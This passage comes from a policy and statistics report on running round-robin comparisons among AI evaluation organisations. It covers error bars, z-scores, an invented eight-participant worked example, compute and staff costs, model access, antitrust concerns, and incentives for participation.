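Both formulas for combining uncertainties assume that x and X are independent. If X is the median of the participants' results, it depends partly on each participant's x. The effect is usually small with eight participants, and the organiser can remove it by comparing each participant's result with the median of the others.

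### Why the usual error bar is too wide

Most published error bars for benchmark scores account for the choice of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. This standard error shows how much the score might change with another set of similar questions.

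In a round robin, most of this error cancels out when the organiser compares participants, because they all get the same questions. The international committee that writes guides on measurement discusses the same effect in electrical resistors calibrated against a single standard (JCGM, 2008). An error in the standard shifts all the resistors' values in the same direction, so it has little effect on a comparison between two of them.

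NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It finds that the usual formula gives confidence intervals that are too wide for accuracy on a fixed benchmark. To compare participants, the organiser needs to know how much scores on the same questions vary from run to run.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to zero never reduced it. One model averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The item-sampling formula gives 2.2 points, so an organiser who used it would have overestimated the relevant error by a factor of two.

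If each participant has run the test only once, the organiser can still estimate the error by comparing participants' results item by item. If two participants' methods are equivalent, then when only one of them solves an item, it is equally likely to be either, as in a coin toss. With D such items, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √D items.

*WatchPoint* (2026) gives an idea of how many disagreements to expect. It ran one coding model twice at temperature zero under conditions that should have given identical first attempts, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. By the coin-toss rule, the two totals would typically differ by about 11 tasks, or 1.1 percentage points. Scores on small groups of tasks were much less stable. In one project with about 20 tasks, the pass rate fell from 30% to zero. An organiser should therefore be cautious about drawing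 conclusions from a participant's deviation on a small subset of items.

Comparing results item by item and averaging repeated runs both make small differences easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Their scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant without either method, by 8 points with item-by-item comparison alone, and by only 2 to 4 points with both. Two evaluators testing the same model should gain at least as much, since the model will mostly fail the same items in both evaluations.

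Item-sampling error does matter for claims about how good the model is at programming in general, and for comparisons between evaluators that used different tasks, as the US and UK institutes did with o1. It also matters if the organiser wants to predict a participant's deviation on a future test. A harness that gains five points on these 200 items may gain two on the next 200, because it only helps with certain kinds of task.

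### What the pilot's tables show

The GSM8K test set used in the 2024 pilot has 1,319 problems, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). For the US score of 96.4%, the item-sampling formula gives √(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 1,319), or 0.51 points. For the UK score of 94.8%, it gives 0.61 points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published matching error bars of ±0.5 and ±0.6. These error bars therefore include uncertainty from the choice of problems, even though both institutes used the same ones.

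Taken at face value, the two errors combine to 0.8 points, so the 1.6-point gap between the US and the UK is on the border of statistical significance. Comparing the results problem by problem could settle the matter. The model got about 48 problems wrong in the US test and 69 in the UK test, a difference of 21. If the institutes' results disagreed on only 31 problems, chance would produce a difference of about √31, or 5.6, and the difference of 21 would be strong evidence that their methods differed. If the 48 and the 69 had no problems in common, the results would disagree on 117 problems, chance would produce a difference of about 11, and the evidence would be weak. The published tables give only totals, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

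Singapore's uncorrected score was 6.5 points below the US score. Interpreting this difference doesn't require the same care, because it is nearly seven times the combined error even with the error bars that are too wide.

On SQuAD2.0, the reading test, the US scored 9.4 points above the UK. Their published errors of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5, so the gap is 19 times the error. Miller warns that errors for reading tests are often too small, because several questions concern the same passage and are not independent. Correcting for this tripled the error on DROP, a similar test. If the error on SQuAD2.0 also tripled, the gap would still be six times the error, so the institutes' different prompting methods must account for nearly all of the gap, and more runs would only have measured it more precisely.

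A real gap can be too small to matter. With σ at 2.5 points, the GSM8K gap is 0.6σ, which few users would care about even if a difference in method caused it. The SQuAD2.0 gap is much larger, at 3.8σ.

### Eight participants, three runs each

In this invented exercise, eight participants follow a common protocol and run each of 200 agent tasks three times. Users have said that a five-point error could change their decisions, so σ is 2.5 points, half that error.

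Three runs are about right for this purpose. By Bjarnason and colleagues' method, three runs per participant give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two participants if single runs have a standard deviation of two points. Detecting a two-point difference would take 16 runs each.

| Participant | Three runs (%) | Mean (%) | d | z | U as reported | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
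| P1 | 60.5, 63.0, 62.5 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| P2 | 64.0, 61.5, 66.5 | 64.0 | +2.0 | +0.8 | 2.9 | +0.6 |
| P3 | 59.0, 61.5, 62.5 | 61.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| P4 | 65.0, 61.0, 63.0 | 63.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| P5 | 61.5, 64.0, 60.5 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| P6 | 52.0, 55.5, 51.5 | 53.0 | −9.0 | −3.6 | 2.5 | −2.8 |
| P7 | 62.5, 65.5, 65.5 | 64.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 | +1.1 |
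| P8 | 62.5, 59.5, 58.0 | 60.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 | −0.3 |

The reference value is the median of the eight means, 62.0%. To find its uncertainty, the organiser needs a measure of spread that one bad result can't distort. The means' median distance from the reference value is 1.5 points, and multiplying it by 1.483 gives the equivalent of a standard deviation, 2.2 points. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Chemical Proficiency Testing Statistical Manual* (2024) gives the formula for the uncertainty, which here is u(X) = 1.25 × 2.2 ÷ √8, or 1.0 point. U(X) is twice that, or 2.0 points.

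To estimate repeatability, the organiser calculates the variance of each participant's three runs, averages the eight variances and takes the square root, which gives 2.0 points. Three runs from one participant would give an unreliable estimate. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points for different agents, and some of that range is probably chance. JCGM puts the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from three observations at 52%. Pooling all eight participants reduces it to about 18%.

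**Reproducibility.** Without P6, the participants' means have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Averaging three runs removes some of the random error in a single run, so the organiser adds it back. The reproducibility of a single run is then √(1.6² − 2.0²/3 + 2.0²), or 2.3 points. With P6 included, it is 4.0 points. The report should give both figures, because P6's trouble may turn out to be a weakness of the protocol. Without P6, reproducibility is only slightly worse than the repeatability of 2.0 points, and an analysis of variance shows no significant differences among the other seven participants.

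P6 has a z-score of −3.6, which calls for action, but the reference value is rather uncertain. Eurachem recommends a modified score, z′, when u(X) is more than 0.3σ. Here u(X) is 1.0 and 0.3σ is 0.75, so the modified score is −9 ÷ √(2.5² + 1.0²), or −3.3, which still calls for action. Thompson and colleagues dislike z′ because it hides the weakness of the reference value. They would publish the ordinary z-scores and label them provisional. If the organiser had used the spread of all eight means, 3.6 points, in place of σ, P6 would have scored only −2.5, because its own bad result would have increased that spread.

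P6 also fails on its En number, and so does P7, although P7's deviation is only 2.5 points. P7 reported its standard uncertainty where the form asked for the expanded one. With the correct value of 2.0, its En number falls to 0.9. P8's expanded uncertainty of 6.9 points is too wide because P8 used the item-sampling formula, so it could have been seven points off and still passed. The organiser could avoid both mistakes by calculating the uncertainties itself from the pooled repeatability, which gives every evaluator an expanded uncertainty of 2 × 2.0 ÷ √3, or 2.3 points.

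#### Finding the cause

P6 scored normally on the check items that everyone ran before the main test, so its access to the model is probably sound. The organiser next sorts the 200 tasks by the model's results in the other seven participants' 21 runs. The model solved 88 tasks every time, failed 42 every time, and had mixed results on 70.

The 70 mixed tasks cause most of the random variation and reveal little about any one participant. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ran one model five times on 32 coding scenarios. Half of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

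The 88 reliable tasks are more informative. P6 failed 16 of them in all three runs, which accounts for eight of its nine missing points. Its transcripts show that the agent wrote correct programs for all 16, but the harness stopped each program at the five-minute limit. P6 had used slower computers than the others, and the programs needed six or seven minutes to run on them.

P6 reruns the test on faster machines and scores 61.5%. The organiser reports this beside the original 53.0% and rewrites the protocol to limit the amount of computation instead of time, because a time limit makes the test harder for participants with slower hardware.

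### Why three participants are too few

The relative error of an estimated spread is about 1/√(2(p−1)), where p is the number of participants. This is 50% for three participants and 27% for eight. Reducing it to 20% requires 14 participants, more than the number of members in the International Network.

Suppose the evaluators' results have a standard deviation of two points. With three evaluators, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.0 to 12.6 points, so the protocol could be excellent or almost useless. With eight, it runs from 1.3 to 4.1 points. Extra runs by the same three evaluators don't solve the problem, because they give a more precise estimate of each evaluator's result but not of how much a fourth evaluator's would differ.

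Three results also make a poor consensus value. The median is one participant's own result, so that participant's deviation is always zero. The Australian manual requires at least six results for a consensus reference value, but sets no minimum when the reference value is independent. Three institutes can therefore learn something useful about their own deviations if the organiser has an independent value, but they can't establish the protocol's reproducibility.

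### What pairwise checks can detect

Two organisations can compare results without a round robin, as when an outsider reruns a developer's benchmark. Epoch AI has compared its own scores on the GPQA-Diamond science questions with the reported scores for eight models, each from a different developer. The models are now old, but the comparison is still a good guide to the method's strengths and limits.

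| Model | Reported (%) | Epoch AI (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
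| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But this test could only detect gaps of at least about four to six points, depending on the model. It would have detected a fault as large as Singapore's on GSM8K, but not a three-point gain that a developer got from a favourable prompt.

Epoch AI's standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so these standard errors are too large for this comparison. The eight gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, less than any of the standard errors. The test could probably have detected much smaller gaps with repeated runs on both sides, compared question by question.

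Across all the models, the average gap is +0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to +2.0, so a large average advantage for the developers is unlikely. The Mistral figure came from a third party because the company had not published one. The seven scores that developers reported themselves are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.1, and six of the seven are higher. This suggests that developers get slightly better results from their own models, but the evidence is weak because it depends on leaving out the Mistral model after seeing the data.

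No analysis of these pairs can show whether the developers' scores or Epoch AI's are more accurate. A one-point average gap could mean that developers choose settings that raise their scores, or that Epoch AI's harness produces slightly low scores for every model. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison would not reveal a systematic bias in its own method. If six other evaluators had tested the same models, the organiser could have seen whether the developers' scores or Epoch AI's differed from the others.

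### Scores near 0 or 100%

Evaluators will agree closely on a test that is too easy, whatever their methods. If the reference value is 96% and σ is 2.5, even a participant that marks every answer correct gets a z-score of only +1.6. A small gap between high scores can also mean a large difference in the number of errors. The 1.6-point gap between the US and UK scores on GSM8K means the model made 44% more errors in the UK's test.

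Some of those errors may come from faults in the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found faults in about 5% of GSM8K's problems. That would be about 66 problems in the test set, more than the 48 that the model got wrong in the US test. When a model makes so few errors, its score partly depends on whether it happens to match wrong answers in the answer key.

The organiser should choose a test on which the shared model scores between 30% and 70%. The test should still include some tasks that the model nearly always solves, because tasks like these exposed P6's fault.

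Very hard tests cause a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. Chemists face it when a sample contains almost none of the substance they are measuring. Thompson and colleagues allow z-scores in such cases only if participants report the actual figure rather than "not detected", and if neither the reference value nor σ comes from the participants' results. The organiser of an AI exercise can apply the same conditions to a test on which most participants report scores of 0 to 3%.

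### Results based on several attempts

Participants must also combine the results of repeated attempts in the same way. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran an agent three times on planning and optimisation tasks. Its pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, was 15 to 19 points higher than its average pass rate, depending on task difficulty. A participant that submitted pass@3 when the protocol asked for the average would get a z-score of at least +6, even if it ran the test correctly.

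If the protocol calls for pass@k, participants should calculate it from all their attempts. For an item solved in c of m attempts, Bjarnason and colleagues give the formula 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in five attempts, the average is 0.4, but pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9, because only one of the ten possible groups of three attempts contains no success.

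Pass@k also changes the differences between participants. If one participant's agent solves each task half the time and another's solves it 70% of the time, they are 20 points apart on average but only 10 points apart on pass@3. On hard tasks, pass@3 widens the gap, turning success rates of 5% and 10% into 14% and 27%. The organiser therefore needs a separate σ for pass@k, and should calculate deviations from the average pass rate as well.

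### False alarms

If participants' errors have a standard deviation of σ, about one sound result in twenty will have a z-score beyond 2, and about three in a thousand will be beyond 3. An exercise with eight participants and five tests produces 40 z-scores. Even if all 40 results are sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one will be beyond 2 and a 10% chance that at least one will be beyond 3. A single warning is therefore a reason to check the logs, and a second for the same participant in the same direction is a reason to investigate.

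The risk is much smaller when the measurements are more precise than users need. In the worked example, random error in a deviation has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A participant with no real bias would need an error more than three times that size to reach the five-point warning limit.

En gives false alarms when participants understate their uncertainty, which seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If every stated uncertainty were half its proper size, about a third of sound results would fail the En test.

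The organiser can check its calculations with a null test, by applying them to data with no real differences between participants. If it has run the protocol twenty times itself, it can divide 18 of the runs into six groups of three and treat each group as a participant. If the calculations flag one of these groups, the organiser has probably set σ too low or underestimated the run-to-run variation.

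Thompson and colleagues advise against ranking participants by their z-scores, because ranks change from round to round much more than the scores do. In the worked example, P1 and P5 tie for first with deviations of zero and P7 comes seventh, but the data contain no good evidence that any of the three is a better evaluator than the others.

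## What it costs and why organisations may decline

An exercise with eight participants produces much better statistics than one with three, but the organiser has to persuade all eight to pay for the work and accept the risks.

### Computing

The cybersecurity strand of the International Network's 2025 agent exercise is a realistic guide to the size of a test. It had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so a participant could use up to about 3 billion tokens on each model.

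Developers charge much more per token for output (the text a model writes) than for input (the text it reads). An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so most of its tokens are input the model has already read. The provider can store this input temporarily in a cache and charge very little for reading it again.

OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens of new input to GPT-6.2 Astra, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same prices for new input and output for Claude Fable 5.2. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that Anthropic charges $0.20 for reading cached input and $10 for storing new input in the cache.

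The estimates below are for the full 2.975 billion tokens. They assume that 2% of the tokens are output and, where caching works, that 90% are cached input, though these shares will differ for real agents.

| Model | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5,300 | $25,700 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $5,400 | $25,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,900 | $12,900 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,300 | $6,400 |

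A small flaw in a harness can stop caching from working. For example, if the harness puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the provider cannot reuse its stored copy of the rest, and the participant pays four or five times as much.

Most participants would stay well below the ceiling. Seah and colleagues found that Model F usually stopped working on a task long before it reached the token limit. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, the harder benchmark, but neither model improved much after 1 million tokens. Five attempts with a limit of 1 million tokens would have cut the ceiling by 80% and lost little information.

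Newer models make better use of a large token budget, so an organiser can't rely on that saving. UK AISI has used 50 million tokens per attempt for short hacking tasks. At that budget, the test could use up to 59.5 billion tokens, which would cost $107,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra even with caching. The organiser could reserve the large budget for part of the test, such as thirty tasks with three attempts each, which would cost at most about $8,100.

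Published costs for a programming test, FrontierCode 2.0, suggest these estimates are about right. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high reasoning effort, so 1,190 attempts would cost about $8,000. At maximum effort it averaged $44.70 per task, or about $53,000 for the same number of attempts, and scored lower than at a cheaper setting. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable, but at maximum effort it averaged $12.82 per task and scored nearly the same as Fable at high effort. The organiser should therefore measure the cost per task in a small trial before setting the budget.

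### Staff and annotation

Staff time will probably cost more than computing. In the leakage and fraud strand of the agent exercise, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which produced 2,808 transcripts. Annotators gave each transcript a verdict and judged other qualities, such as whether the agent's reasoning matched its actions. Each institute annotated one to three languages, or 312 to 936 transcripts. If each transcript takes ten minutes, that is 52 to 156 hours of work per institute.

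The members also translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. Some tools then failed because names in the tasks no longer matched those in the tools. A first round robin can avoid this work by using only English.

The next table gives a rough budget for the three-stage design with eight participants. It assumes that everyone uses GPT-6.2 Astra with caching and that a day of staff time costs $1,000.

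| Item | Basis | One participant | Eight participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring fixed transcripts by hand | 220 transcripts, 15 minutes each | $7,000 | $56,000 |
| Common protocol | 1,190 attempts, up to 2.5 million tokens each | $5,400 | $43,000 |
| Own method | 1,190 attempts, up to 10 million tokens each | $21,400 | $171,000 |
| Set-up, tuning and analysis | 30 days | $30,000 | $240,000 |
| Organiser's staff | 150 days | – | $150,000 |
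| Total | | $64,000 | $660,000 |

Labour makes up about two-thirds of this total. If the limit for the own-method stage rose to 50 million tokens, the total would double to about $1.35 million, and computing would make up two-thirds of it. Trial runs and reruns would add to either figure.

A large developer could easily afford $64,000. The US government institute has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so taking part would use less than 1% of it. A small nonprofit might struggle to find the money and would also lose more than seven weeks of one engineer's time. The organiser should pay all participants' computing costs from a common fund, because evaluators who received credits directly from the model's developer would owe a favour to the company whose score they might contradict.

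### Access

Participants that test a released model can buy access like any other customer, but ordinary access may not be enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a public service may limit the rate of requests so tightly that evaluators can't collect enough results for statistical significance. Its safeguards may also hide what the model can do. The agreement with the supplier should therefore set higher rate limits and specify which safeguards are on.

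Restricted access to a model can complicate recruitment. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, and organisations have to apply to Anthropic to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research. A round robin on its hacking abilities could go ahead only if Anthropic approved every participant, including any rival developers.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. They would support different kinds of round robin.

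| Level | What the evaluator gets | Suitable exercise |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, and minimal information about the model | Benchmarks and agent tasks |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as token probabilities, and substantial information | The same, with closer checks that the model hasn't changed |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it, and comprehensive information | Searches for a planted property with interpretability tools |

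A first exercise needs only AL1, preferably with the model's written reasoning, which can help show whether a low score reflects a refusal or a lack of ability.

Time is harder to obtain. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An exercise that allows ten working days for tuning alone can't fit into that time, which is a strong reason to use a model already on sale.

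### Developers

Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely, but note that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. They recommend temporary accounts, access to only the information each person needs, and records of who did what.

A developer may refuse to supply token probabilities because others can use them to work out parts of a model's architecture. The organiser can then omit the single-letter test and rely on the check items.

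A developer may also object to giving a rival access to its model, but the rival can already buy access if the model has been released. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted each other as testers in 2025 on that basis. Sharing an unreleased model would let a rival learn about its abilities early, but a first exercise does not need to include one.

Bad publicity is a more serious risk, although developers already publish comparisons with their rivals, often on unequal terms. Franzen notes that Anthropic's release comparison on FrontierCode 2.0 used a higher effort setting for Fable 5.2 than for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, and pointed out that Fable's results left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. A developer that thinks its competitors measure its models unfairly should welcome a common procedure. A round robin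 with one shared model also can't rank developers' products, and if the model comes from a company that isn't taking part, no participant's product gets a score.

An outside evaluation also takes up the time of security staff, lawyers and engineers, and a long one can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate it and using standard terms such as AEF-1, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. Testing an older snapshot removes the risk of delay, though the developer still has to keep that snapshot running.

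#### Antitrust

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a recent lawsuit has given developers reason to think about it. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the case rests largely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement the same day.

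According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to restrain themselves, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. In a round robin, companies would agree only on how to run a test, and each would remain free to release whatever it liked. The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that joint testing is illegal, but a cautious company lawyer may still advise against any new project with competitors while the case continues.

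In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the US Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety within existing law. If these experts think current law can handle agreements to slow down, they would presumably worry less about a shared test, though the Chamber didn't ask them about one.

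One expert doubted that the authorities can weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, partly because of a Supreme Court decision about a professional society of engineers. If that is right, the organiser should design the exercise to avoid harming competition rather than rely on the argument that a round robin makes AI safer. Developers would send their results only to the organiser, meetings would keep to an agenda on testing, and nobody would discuss prices or release dates. Above all, the participants should not agree to withhold a model from release because it gets a certain score.

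*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The organiser could ask for a business review letter before the exercise. It could also ask the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to cover joint testing in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies last issued these guidelines in 2000 and are now revising them.

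The organiser should keep its request separate from AI companies' campaign for an antitrust exemption. The companies have asked Congress and regulators for broad protection so that they can slow development together, and the Trump administration has dismissed this as an attempt to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the companies' sincerity. The companies have some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

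### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator has the most to lose from a large deviation, because it has little to sell besides its judgement. It also gains little from a small deviation, as long as customers don't ask for round-robin results. Delayed naming would help an evaluator with a fault it can fix, but it can't protect one whose methods are poor, and customers would be right to want to know about poor methods.

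Some evaluators have spent years building private tests and would refuse to share them with competitors. They can take part without sharing them, because the organiser can write new items for the exercise. But an evaluator whose main strength is writing good questions can't demonstrate that strength using someone else's questions.

Evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to deal with. Evaluators need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and some also rely on them for income or free tokens. An evaluator that correctly shows a developer has underestimated its own model's hacking ability may still lose its next contract. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often commission outside evaluations voluntarily, so a company doesn't have to invite the same evaluator again.

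The organiser can reduce this risk by arranging access and payment itself. It can also ask the supplier to promise in writing that no result will affect an evaluator's future access. Such a promise would be difficult to enforce, since a developer can find another reason to choose someone else. Using an open-weight model from a company that none of the evaluators work for would be safer.

### Governments

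Government institutes may have secret tests, or staff with security clearances who can't describe their methods to outsiders. An institute in this position can still follow a common protocol with public tasks. It could also run its own method and submit only the score, but then the organiser couldn't rescore its transcripts or find the cause of a deviation.

Staff are the main constraint for the smaller institutes. Scoring the fixed transcripts takes about seven days and no computing, so it would be a sensible way for a new institute to start.

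Political pressure can make even an experienced institute an unreliable participant. At the US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a new director lost the job within days in April. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

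By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

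The centre took part in the 2024 pilot and tested o1, so it has useful experience. But it no longer publishes its own findings, so it may be unable to sign a plan that commits it to publishing a deviation. An organiser should invite the centre but not make the exercise depend on it, and should recruit at least one more participant than the statistics require. For now, the centre would also be a poor choice of organiser.

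The US government is still interested in testing. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework covers models rather than evaluators, so it doesn't provide a round robin, but it could create demand for one. If a government test leads officials to ask a company to hold back a model, the company will want to know whether another competent evaluator would have got the same score.

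### Repeating one test or covering more risks

All three groups could object that evaluators are too scarce to repeat one another's work. In the almost 450 working days budgeted above, the same people could build and run tests for several risks that nobody has measured properly. One rough measurement of a neglected risk is usually worth more than an eighth measurement of a familiar one. This is the best argument against a round robin, and it should limit how often anyone holds one.

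However, acting on a wrong score can also do harm. Charnock and colleagues distinguish false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability, from false positives, in which they overestimate it. A false negative could lead a company to release a dangerous model, while a false positive could needlessly delay a useful one. More tests will not prevent either error if the same faulty harness or lenient judge model produces all the scores.

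A round robin can also improve participants' later evaluations. If the eight participants complete 100 evaluations in the following year, and the exercise exposes a fault that would have spoiled five of them, the total cost of $660,000 works out at $132,000 per corrected evaluation. That is far too much for a row in a public leaderboard, but cheap when a company will use the result to decide whether to release a model that can attack power stations.

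Nobody knows how many evaluations a round robin would correct. In the 2024 pilot, a fault at one of the three institutes lowered its first score by more than six points, whereas Epoch AI found no significant gap in its eight comparisons with reported scores. Both cases involved questions with short, definite answers. Agent tests have produced much larger differences between harnesses and between judges. The organiser should therefore choose an agent test whose results already influence decisions rather than a standard question set.

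Evaluators could also choose a cheaper compromise, keeping their separate tests but including 20 shared tasks, with five attempts at each. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, this would cost each evaluator at most about $450 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The random error in each participant's score would have a standard deviation of no more than five points, so a gap of more than 14 points between two participants would be hard to attribute to chance. The set would be too small to detect a judge model that adds five points to scores, but it would reveal a badly broken harness and leave evaluators nearly all their time for other risks.

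### What could make participation normal

Ordinary testing laboratories face many of the same costs and embarrassments. They take part in comparisons largely because they are expected to do so to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory that refuses may lose its accreditation and then its customers, because many customers and regulators accept results only from accredited laboratories.

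An AI evaluator could seek accreditation under the same standard, but this would do little to encourage participation in round robins unless customers demanded accreditation. A developer that commissions an outside evaluation voluntarily can choose any evaluator, accredited or not. Several other measures could give evaluators and developers a reason to take part.

| Measure | How it could encourage participation | What exists now |
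|---|---|---|
| Funding | Grants cover the costs of those who take part | Any funder could start |
| Conditions for access | Developers give deeper or longer access to evaluators that take part | AEF-1, a voluntary standard that could include such a condition |
| EU Code of Practice | Regulators accept round-robin results as evidence of reproducibility | The Code, which already requires reproducibility |
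| Procurement | Governments buy evaluations only from participants | Any government could add this to its contracts |
| Audit laws | Only evaluators that take part can carry out compulsory audits | Depends on a law that makes audits compulsory |

The EU Code is the most promising legal measure because its requirement already applies to the companies that have signed it. A developer that reruns its own test shows only that it can repeat its own result. The same result from seven other organisations is much better evidence of reproducibility, and the European Commission's AI Office could give developers a reason to supply models and submit results by saying that it would accept that evidence.

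The Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain exactly what this means. Charnock and colleagues think their three levels of access match the standards the Code mentions, which range from current best practice to more innovative methods. Guidance from the AI Office could define "appropriate" and state how long a snapshot should remain available.

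Any condition for access or contracts should at first require evaluators only to take part, not to reach a particular score. A sound result can trigger a warning by chance, and nobody has yet shown that a good score in an AI round robin predicts good work elsewhere. A pass mark would also let developers use one unlucky result to exclude an evaluator they disliked.

Funding is the easiest place to start because it requires no new law or agreement among governments. A foundation or research ministry could pay for a first exercise if the organiser agrees to publish the plan and the results. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money, so at least one developer sees a case for public spending on evaluation. Some of that money could pay for comparisons with other evaluators.
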